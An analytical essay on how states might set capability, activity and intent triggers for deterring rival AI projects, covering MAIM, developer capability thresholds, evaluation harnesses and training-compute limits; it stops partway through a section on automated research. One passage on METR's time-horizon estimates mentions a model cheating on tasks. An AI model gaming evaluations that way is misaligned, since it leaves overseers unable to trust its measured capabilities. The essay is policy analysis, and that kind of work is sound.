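# Capability, activity and intent triggers for deterring rival AI projects

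## What a deterrence trigger is and the three kinds

Deterrence means dissuading someone from an action by threatening to penalize it. Strategists developed most of its modern theory between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, with nuclear weapons in mind. More recently, researchers have asked whether a state could threaten to disrupt a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project and so keep that rival from building a system powerful enough to dominate everyone else. The best-known proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

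A deterrent threat needs a trigger, a condition that sets off the response once the threatening state believes the rival has met it. That belief depends on intelligence reports, which can be wrong. The condition might be something the rival's AI models can do, something its laboratories are doing, or something its leaders say or seem to intend.

### The parts of a deterrent threat

*Refining MAIM* (Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, uses American policy on Taiwan to illustrate the parts of deterrence. The unwanted action is a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, and the trigger is the start of that attack. The threat is possible American military intervention together with severe economic measures, and it works if Beijing expects the harm from these to outweigh what it would gain by taking Taiwan. Washington deliberately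 keeps its commitment vague, so China has to infer the trigger. A trigger that the deterring state has communicated to its rival is called a red line.

Over Taiwan, the trigger and the unwanted action are almost the same event. The same is true of nuclear deterrence between the great powers. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a rival may own missiles without provoking a response, and the response begins when it launches them. (They add that for states outside the official nuclear club, the line is building the weapon, which is closer to the AI case.) With AI, a state wants to prevent a rival from becoming dominant or losing control of its own system, and a response that waits for either comes too late. The trigger therefore has to be something earlier that only suggests the harm may follow, and most of the difficulty in drafting one comes from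 this gap between trigger and harm.

Deterrence can work in two ways. Deterrence by denial convinces the rival that the action will probably fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares it to protecting a car with cameras, anti-theft devices and an empty back seat so that a thief goes elsewhere. A military example is arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences that would outweigh the gains even if the action succeeds, such as sanctions after a successful invasion.

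Punishment and denial normally require different timing. A state that threatens punishment can wait until its rival has acted, since sanctions hurt just as much afterwards, but one that relies on denial has to act while it can still stop the rival. If the more dramatic forecasts about AI are right, this difference shrinks, because a rival that already held a decisive advantage would have little to fear from punishment. Both kinds of threat would then need a trigger well before the rival gained that advantage.

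### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

MAIM is based on the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could overpower its rivals, possibly including their nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on that state's promises of restraint, so they would sabotage the project before it produced superintelligence, and a government that foresaw the sabotage would hold back. The responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and physical attack on AI facilities to broader hostilities. The earlier steps are forms of denial, but Abecassis argues that theAI projects are no longer the targets in the broader hostilities, and that the scheme then crosses into punishment. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could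 devastate the other even after absorbing a first strike, but the resemblance is limited. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, describe MAIM as preemption and liken it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

Researchers disagree about whether such a regime exists, and whether it would work if it did. Hendrycks and colleagues present it as the situation that states are in by default. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, split that claim into three premises, with China as the threatening state for simplicity. He put about 70% on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Given that, he put about 60% on Chinese attacks that would delay American AI by at least six months, and given both, about 60% on the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. Multiplying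 the three (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, and they are not independent, since Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to escalate. He treats whether such a regime is desirable as a separate question. Some researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, propose alternatives. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient to discourage conflict.

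### Seven conditions, three of them about the trigger

Drawing partly on Mazarr's earlier work, Abecassis lists what has to hold for deterrence to succeed:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. The deterring state can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its capability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to carry out the threat is credible.
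6. The threatened cost exceeds the rival's potential net gain.
7. The rival is responsive enough to costs and benefits.

The first three conditions concern the trigger, and conditions 4 to 7 concern the threat and the rival's reasoning about it. Even a state with the strongest means of attack can fail the first three. Suppose it sets the trigger at a single data centre above a certain size. Condition 1 fails if the rival can train an equally powerful model across five smaller sites, however good the state's satellites are. Condition 2 fails if the rival can hide the large site underground. Condition 3 turns a private trigger into a red line, but it can conflict with condition 2. A state that knows about a rival's progress only through a spy may be unable to announce a precise line without revealing how it would know that the rival had crossed it.

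Abecassis thinks the major problem with MAIM is its lack of effective, monitorable and clear red lines. He also argues that its reasoning about inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, rather than rely on espionage alone. But if a state needs inspections to tell whether a rival has crossed the line, it cannot credibly threaten to respond to a crossing until it has them. It would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, which is much broader and more dangerous coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does offer a useful red line, on automated AI research (AI systems designing their successors without human researchers), and that deterrence does not always need precise lines fixed in advance.

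How early the trigger is set also affects conditions 4 and 5. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They also expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think states might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's leading AI systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion, with each generation of AI speeding up the creation of the next. An early trigger may therefore be met before any leader would act on it, and by the time a late one is met, leaders may be willing to act but have too little time.

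A state can lose the means to deter a rival AI project as well as the will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warned in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of ballistic attack, which they considered dangerously unstable.

### Capability, activity and intent

A capability trigger is a condition on what a rival's AI models can do. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* names "critical capabilities" including highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research and development. A threat to respond if a rival's model reached one of these would have a capability trigger.

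An activity trigger is a condition on what a rival's laboratories are doing, such as training a model, handing AI research over to AI systems, or hardening their sites (protecting them against spying, theft, cyberattack or physical attack). Hendrycks and Khoja defend a red line of this kind, which a rival would cross by having a huge fleet of AI systems autonomously engineer the next generation.

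An intent trigger depends on what a rival's leaders declare or what other governments believe they intend. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's phrase "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" partly describes a purpose. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but other governments have to judge the intentions of the people who ordered it to decide whether it is part of such a bid.

These three categories are a way to sort proposals, which often mix them. *Superintelligence Strategy* alone contains examples of all three. The distinction is still useful because the same phrase can describe two different triggers. Fully autonomous AI research is a capability in that paper's appendix but an activity in the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja defend. If a laboratory had a model that could do the research but left it idle, or kept human researchers in charge of every step, a capability trigger would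 fire and an activity trigger would not.

Hardening a project also blurs the line between activity and intent triggers. Guards, thicker walls and stricter network controls are activities, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardened its project while dismissing demands for transparency and negotiation, other states would have ample confirmation of belligerent intent. A rival reading such a policy needs to know whether hardening alone is a trigger, or only hardening combined with a refusal to talk.

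### One project under three triggers

Consider an invented country that sets out to build superintelligence, with invented dates.

| Month | Event | Trigger that it would set off | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The president announces a programme to reach superintelligence first | Intent | 30 months |
| 12 | Laboratories finish a large data centre and start training a model | Activity | 18 months |
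| 27 | The model passes a test of whether it can do an AI researcher's job unaided | Capability | 3 months |
| 30 | The model's successors give the country a decisive lead | The outcome to prevent | None |

The last column is the breakout time, the interval between crossing the trigger and reaching the outcome. A trigger is useful for denial only if the breakout time is longer than a rival government needs to detect the crossing, decide what to do and act. If detection takes two months and the response another two, the capability trigger in the table comes a month too late, while the activity trigger leaves 14 months to spare and the announcement leaves 26.

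The early triggers lack certainty. In month 0 the rival government has only given a speech. The programme may never be funded, or the president may be talking to voters. Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), reports that all the major American AI laboratories have named superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most cognitive work) as their goal, so a trigger on declared ambition alone would already have fired. By month 12 there are buildings and chips to observe, though a large data centre can also serve ordinary commercial customers. By month 27 there is much less doubt about what the model can do, but some remains about what its owners will do with it, since passing the test does not commit them to letting the model work on its own design.

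The table shows the usual order, but it can change. A government that wants to avoid sabotage has good reason not to announce its intent, so construction may be the earliest sign, or espionage may reveal the intent later. Developers can also produce a capability without intending to. Abecassis notes that a model built to excel at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Still, a drafter who wants more warning has to set the trigger further from the harm, and the further away it is, the more projects it covers that would never have caused that harm.

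### Three tests for a trigger

A trigger of any kind can be judged on how observable it is, how well it resists gaming, and how likely someone is to misread an act as escalation.

Observability is how reliably and how early a rival can tell whether the condition holds. AI is hard to observe. Rendall and colleagues write that it cannot easily be counted, as planes or missiles can, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Abecassis adds that developers struggle to predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training. A foreign government faces the same uncertainty and must also judge the project from outside.

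Poor observability can produce two kinds of error, and Arnold gives an example of each. The first is a false alarm, in which the trigger appears to be met but the rival is not pursuing the deterred goal. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The second is a missed warning. American spies might fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, so the United States would not respond. Arnold thinks either error could be existential for the state that made it.

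Gaming a trigger means pursuing the deterred goal while staying, or appearing to stay, on the permitted side of it. The most common form in this literature is salami slicing, where a rival advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Delaney describes how the United States could add computing capacity and enlarge its training runs gradually, so that China never sees a clear jump to react to. Another form is deception. Arnold expects that a state fearing sabotage might spread false information to make its programme look less advanced than it is.

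Writing the trigger more precisely only partly helps. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found its participants divided on red lines for autonomous AI research. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. The study covered responses by developers and governments in general, not threats between states, but the same problem applies to those threats. A limit on a data centre's power draw is easy to check, but a rival can also easily stay under it. A trigger such as "a bid for dominance" is harder to evade, but both sides would argue over whether anyone had made one.

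The remaining test is how easily either side could mistake an act with some other purpose for escalation. The deterring state may mistake a commercial project for a military one, and the rival may mistake monitoring for an attack, since spying to check on an AI programme looks much like spying to steal from it. Arnold describes how this could lead each government to suspect that the other will strike if it believes superintelligence is close, which gives each a reason to strike earlier.

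Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame the pursuit of superintelligence and say that MAIM's proposals would reduce the danger. They may well be right about the source of the danger, but whoever drafts a trigger still decides which ordinary acts, such as a bulk purchase of chips or a new perimeter fence, count as a provocation.

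## Setting a trigger on what a rival's models can do

In the invented project above, the capability trigger fired three months before the rival gained a decisive lead, when there was little doubt about what the model could do. Real measurements leave more doubt. To turn a phrase like "can do an AI researcher's job unaided" into a usable condition, a drafter has to choose a capability, a test for it, a score and someone to run the test. AI developers have made these choices for their own models since late 2023, when some began publishing thresholds that require them to add safeguards when reached. Their experience is the best available evidence of how well such conditions work.

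### Choosing the capability

Hendrycks and colleagues propose replacing artificial general intelligence, which they consider too vague to guide policy, with their three critical capabilities: sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and autonomous AI research. AI abilities develop unevenly. Models in 2024, for example, could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter r in "strawberry". There is therefore no clear moment at which a country "has" general intelligence, and if a state tied a threat to that moment, both sides could argue indefinitely about whether it had arrived.

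Of the three capabilities, autonomous AI research matters most for deterring a state, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to emerge from it. A drafter who wants to prevent one country's dominance would therefore start with AI research. The drafter might also include cyberattack, since Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure among the "superweapons" that might let one state subdue others. Virology fits better in policies aimed at terrorists, because the worry is mainly that they might obtain a model that could guide them in engineering a pathogen. A great power already employs expert virologists and gains much less from a model that matches them.

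An older list appears in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American policy research organisation. The paper proposed six "tripwires" for developers to use in promises of the form "if a model has capability X, we will have safeguards Y in place". Two concerned chemical and biological weapons, one for amateurs and one for state programmes. Two more concerned cyber operations, and the last two concerned highly cost-effective persuasion and the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of doing more than $100 billion of damage, or a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion.

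Most of Karnofsky's criteria, such as the requirement that a capability be connected to a plausible way of causing harm, also suit a deterrent trigger. But he was writing for developers, who need time to build safeguards, and he favoured capabilities that would be hard to make safe. A deterring state needs time to stop the rival, so it should ask how long the breakout time would be after the capability appeared, which a developer's list need not cover.

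Skill at programming carries over to AI research, so Abecassis argues in the MIRI paper that a trigger based on research ability would have to be broad enough to catch ordinary progress in programming. That conflicts with the hope in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can keep the benefits of safe AI development while avoiding escalation. Abecassis also expects the speedup that models give human researchers to rise smoothly. If so, no visible event would mark when a model reached the trigger, and the drafter would have to choose how much speedup counts.

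### Choosing the test

A threshold written in words still needs a test to show whether a model has crossed it. Karnofsky observed that companies' thresholds in 2024 left "a lot of room for interpretation". OpenAI's, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" for someone with basic training. The tests were also much easier than the acts that worried people. A model might have to answer questions about biological weapons, but not guide an amateur through making one. A model that fails an easy test almost certainly lacks the dangerous capability, but a pass is little evidence that a model has it.

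Karnofsky's solution was the "limit eval", the hardest evaluation that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through the whole of a safe task that is as difficult as producing a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to help produce a real weapon, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had the capability and act accordingly.

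A developer that acts on that assumption pays for safeguards or delays a release, but a state with a deterrent threat could end up sabotaging another country's laboratory over a capability its models might not have. A test that is good enough for the developer may therefore be too weak for the state, even if both want to detect the same capability.

### How developers judge their own models

In 2026 OpenAI went through this process with its model GPT-6 Astra. The company's Preparedness Framework, which links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

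- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out novel cyberattacks from start to finish against hardened targets when someone gives it only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no model had done so before.

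OpenAI began with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. The company worried that the problems might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both.

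OpenAI based its finding on all of this evidence together. There was no single score at which Astra became Critical, so a foreign government has no number to copy into a trigger. It could copy OpenAI's wording, but someone would still have to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

The 25 days also matter for drafting, because a trigger could fire when a developer can no longer rule a capability out, or only when the developer confirms it. The earlier trigger gives more warning, but it threatens a response to models that may turn out to be below the threshold. With Astra, confirmation came just two days before release, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on 3 September.

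Anthropic uses different categories. Its CB-1 level covers models that can help people make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic bases this mostly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model and had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in it. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can substitute for scarce human expertise. Outsiders can follow this argument, but they would need access to the model and to the experts' assessments to check it properly.

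No common scale lets a foreign government convert one company's levels into another's. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyberattack evaluation it reported, but saw no indication that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities. These results don't establish whether Opus 5.5 would meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. A trigger based on developers' own labels could treat two similar models differently because their developers had written different policies.

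Developers are also finding it harder to give yes-or-no answers about what their models can do. A test is "saturated" when models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator TheZvi complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that the company was relying on impressions instead. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports that the February 2026 version of the company's policy puts less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. That approach may be sensible for a company, but a state still has to decide whether to respond.

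### Choosing the score

Even with full access to a model and an agreed test, the score can depend heavily on how the testers run the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. If a state had set its trigger at 40 hours, roughly a working week, two of the three figures would have met it.

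The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, reported a similar problem in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A model normally works inside a harness, software that passes it information and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information the model has available. The foundation considers the lower score the fair one for comparing companies. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure any of the critical capabilities, but harnesses affect how well models perform on those too.

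A deterring state tests a model to learn the most that its rival could do with it. A rival seeking dominance would use the best harness it had, so if a model's score varies with the harness, the highest score is arguably the relevant one. But the deterring state may not have the rival's harness or even know that it exists. Its own tests can therefore establish a minimum for the model's capability, and cannot easily rule out that the rival is getting more out of it.

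The ceiling can also rise after the test, as Abecassis warns, through further training or a better harness. A model could be below the line when a state tests it in March and above it in June, after software changes that outsiders cannot see. A trigger therefore needs either a schedule for repeating the test or a threshold set below the level the state fears. A lower threshold gives the state more time but also covers more harmless models.

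### What a foreign government can see

OpenAI and Anthropic made these judgements with internal access to their own models, and some outsiders get access too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, tested the model before release, and OpenAI said it would have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. A rival government has to rely on what the developers sell and publish, unless it has negotiated inspections or has a well-placed spy.

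A released model is the easiest to examine, but the public version may not show everything the model can do. OpenAI obtained its published results on recent vulnerabilities using special access meant for cyber defenders, while ordinary users get a more restricted version. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A foreign analyst with an ordinary account would mostly be measuring these refusals, which the rival's own military would not face if it had the unrestricted model.

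Models whose weights (the numbers that determine what a model can do) are public reveal much more about their capabilities, because anyone can run them and, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, readily remove their safeguards. Arnold, in AI Frontiers, notes that leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly, but that their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones. The United States may therefore learn more from Chinese releases, and China more from spying on American companies. Even if both governments adopted an identically worded capability trigger, they would not be equally able to observe whether the other had crossed it.

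Published reports help only with the models that companies choose to describe. System cards give test results at release, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on how it covers unreleased models, although the public version is redacted. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra also concerned an unreleased model, but it contained no scores, and outsiders knew of the finding only because the company chose to share it. These gaps matter a great deal for a trigger on AI research, because a laboratory can use a model to design its successor without offering it to customers.

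Rehman, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls this a problem of threshold observability and contrasts it with the first Soviet nuclear test. After the explosion in Kazakhstan, British and American weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples from the air. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw corroborating intelligence. Rehman doubts that there will be any equivalent to those filters for superintelligence. Neither side is likely to know exactly when the other has crossed the threshold, and each may recognize it slowly and in stages.

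Release does not guarantee that governments will understand a model in time either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which it had developed with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. According to Arnold, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. They could examine R1 once it was out, but by then DeepSeek already had the capability. Such a delay is merely embarrassing when the model is an ordinary commercial product, but it might use up most of the breakout time if the model could automate AI research.

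### Gaming and the cost of candour

A rival government or laboratory could avoid setting off a capability trigger by using its best model only internally, publishing weaker results than it had obtained, or no longer publishing at all. These methods all work against a state that relies on public evidence, and none requires the rival to slow down.

Arnold expects a state that fears sabotage to go further and spread disinformation, which AI could help to design. Arnold thinks such a campaign by China would destabilise deterrence, particularly if the United States recognised the deception. American analysts would then have reason to distrust every modest result from China, including the accurate ones.

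A trigger's meaning can also change without any deception. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes to companies' policies, describes how the CB-2 wording moved from helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" to functionally replacing world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a foreign trigger that referred only to "CB-2" would now have a different meaning, and the company under threat would have changed it. A drafter should therefore copy the full definition into the trigger rather than cite the label.

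More troublingly, a capability trigger could punish candour. OpenAI announced its concern about Astra the day after concluding that it could not rule out the Critical level. It said transparency about the possible shift was important, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Most governments would presumably want a rival's laboratory to behave like this. But if a rival government had threatened to sabotage any project that reached Critical, OpenAI's announcement would have given that government grounds to attack it.

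A laboratory under such a threat would have good reason to keep quiet about what its models can do. It might also avoid the most demanding tests, so that it has no alarming results that it must hide or that could leak. Skipping those tests would leave the rival knowing less and would also weaken the laboratory's own safety, because developers use the same tests to decide which safeguards they need.

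Companies also have reasons to disclose what their models can do. They like to advertise strong results, and published evaluations reassure customers and the companies' own governments. A perfect score on ExploitBench is good publicity as well as a warning. But companies may exaggerate, so a foreign analyst has to allow for that as well as for concealment. The incentive to advertise is weakest for a model that a company or government does not intend to sell.

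A drafter can penalise candour less by threatening a response only to capabilities that the rival has concealed, or by making disclosure the start of talks. The first option protects honest developers, but the deterring state needs espionage to find what others have hidden. The second still leaves developers worrying about what happens if the talks fail. Neither removes the problem, but both seem better than treating a published warning like a secret weapon.

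### Why a drafter might still choose it

The first argument for a capability trigger is that it is closely tied to the harm, since chips and speeches give a rival no decisive advantage unless its models become able to do something dangerous. The trigger therefore covers fewer innocent projects than a limit on computing would. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, as in Arnold's example, the purchase alone would not set it off. Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare data centres that only run consumer AI services, and a capability trigger does so as long as the models there stay below the threshold.

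A capability trigger would apply however a rival developed dangerous AI, including by routes that need little hardware, provided that the deterring state found out. R1 showed that better algorithms can partly make up for fewer chips, so a trigger based on the size of a data centre could miss a rival that relied on them.

The drawback of this precision is that the trigger comes late. Abecassis describes acceptable uses, such as autonomous software development, as extremely close to a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Setting the trigger at the ability to automate research gives more time than waiting for a rival to put its automated researchers to work, but perhaps not much more. Arnold doubts that monitoring could keep up with a takeoff lasting "minutes, hours, or days", a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014. If progress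 takes months, a capability trigger could still leave time to act.

A drafter who accepts that risk might write, "We will respond if any model under the rival's control can complete month-long AI research projects without human researchers, using the best harness known to us and counting cheating as failure." This wording specifies the capability, the length of task, the harness and the scoring rule, and it does not depend on the rival's own labels. To apply it, the deterring state would need to run the model or get reliable results from someone who had, and it could probably do neither for an unreleased model.

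## Setting a trigger on training and automated research

A state that cannot test a rival's unreleased model may still be able to watch the rival build it. Activity triggers depend on this, and most proposals concern two activities, training and automated AI research. In training, a developer sets a model's weights by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. Training a leading model requires an industrial-scale facility that satellites can photograph, but a laboratory can hand its research over to AI systems without any change visible to satellites.

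### What outsiders can see of training

Hendrycks and Khoja write that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Chip orders appear in sales records, construction shows up in satellite images, and the finished site needs a lot of electricity and cooling equipment.

A trigger on training also depends on how small a site an outsider can find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, measures sites in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Sites with more than 100,000 are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites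 of 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Private organisations can measure large sites too. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI development, estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, then the largest AI data centre in operation, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. A site's power capacity limits how many chips it can run at once, so an analyst who also knows which chips are inside can estimate how much computing they could do in, say, three months.

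None of this reveals what the chips are doing. Developers use the same kinds of chip for training and for inference (running a finished model), and the building, power lines and cooling equipment can look the same in both cases. Even under the MIRI treaty, inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to sites to tell training from inference. Scher and colleagues hope that chips will eventually report their own use, but they expect it to take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist covert tampering by a state. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine code on site and report only whether a facility was creating new destabilising models, an idea they call speculative.

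A trigger monitored by satellite is therefore a trigger on the capacity to train, which large cloud providers also have. Monitoring training itself requires inspectors or spies.

### Limits on training compute

The MIRI treaty limits the total number of calculations in a training run, known as its compute. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or multiplication. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The treaty has three limits:

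- Above 10²² FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, the treaty prohibits post-training, which is further training of an existing model.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it prohibits all training runs, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

The top limit is deliberately low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they use compute as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty also presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids arguments about purpose and makes the rule easier to apply, but it treats a careless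 or purely commercial violation like a bid for dominance.

Other drafters have chosen very different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews several proposals, including one by Bilge that would confine development above 10²³ FLOP to a joint international laboratory and one by Miotti and Wasil that would do so above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge also proposes a higher threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 250 times Bilge's lower one. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, so each threshold is a judgement about how much risk to accept.

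A state acting alone would struggle to enforce the treaty's limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the treaty's main limit. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would reach the main limit in about 12 days, and intelligence services might never find a site that small. The treaty deals with small sites through chip registers, inspections and protection for whistleblowers, and a state does not get any of these by issuing a threat.

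The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the lowest training limit a state could enforce without inspectors. If the state can reliably find only sites of 10,000 H100s or more, a rival could run a slightly smaller site for 100 days and reach about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP unnoticed. That puts the limit at around 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the treaty's. A rival might also split one large run into several smaller ones, so the trigger has to specify whether successive runs on the same model count together.

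### How a fixed limit erodes

A compute limit weakens over time even if nobody evades it, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of a threefold reduction each year. The table shows how the compute needed for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall at that rate and at a sixfold rate. The chip counts assume a 100-day run at the efficiency used above.

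| Years from now | Compute needed, falling 3× a year | H100s needed | Compute needed, falling 6× a year | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,700 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,700 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3,900 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,950 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 325 |

After two years, a rival could train the same model with about a ninth of the compute at the slower rate, or a thirty-sixth at the faster one. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer prevent this. The rival would also be harder to catch, since intelligence services could probably find the cluster needed originally but might well miss the smaller one needed now.

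The obvious remedy is to lower the limit every year. Under the MIRI treaty, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses unless the governing states approve it within thirty days. A state that relies on a threat has no such procedure, and its rival might see each reduction as a new demand. The threatening state could announce a schedule of reductions in advance, but it would have to guess the rate. After two years, the limits for the two rates in the table would differ by a factor of four.

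Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That is nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A rival that made such a discovery in secret could get well ahead of any schedule.

Arnold, in AI Frontiers, makes a broader version of this objection. He accepts that states should track compute, chips and data centres, but argues that new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data could matter as much. His main example is DeepSeek's R1, whose developers attributed its low cost partly to better algorithms. He also quotes a judgement that American intelligence agencies had apparently not gone beyond initial research on the company's work.

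R1 is a better argument against a high compute limit than against compute limits in general. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is four times the MIRI limit but less than a sixth of Bilge's higher threshold. By the arithmetic above, about 470 H100s could do that much training in 100 days. A low limit would have covered R1, but a foreign government without inspectors might not have known that DeepSeek had crossed it.

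Hendrycks and colleagues defend compute as a measure by citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute used for a model and its performance on standard tests. They also note that this relationship has held across fifteen orders of magnitude. Over a range that wide, a threefold improvement in algorithms barely affects the relationship. But a drafter has to decide whether a particular rival has crossed a specific threshold, and a factor of three can easily change the answer.

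### Why automated research is the favoured red line

A trigger on automated research is tied more directly to the feared outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues call such research "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from today's research, in which AI systems assist people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed, which in theory would match the output of a million researchers. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

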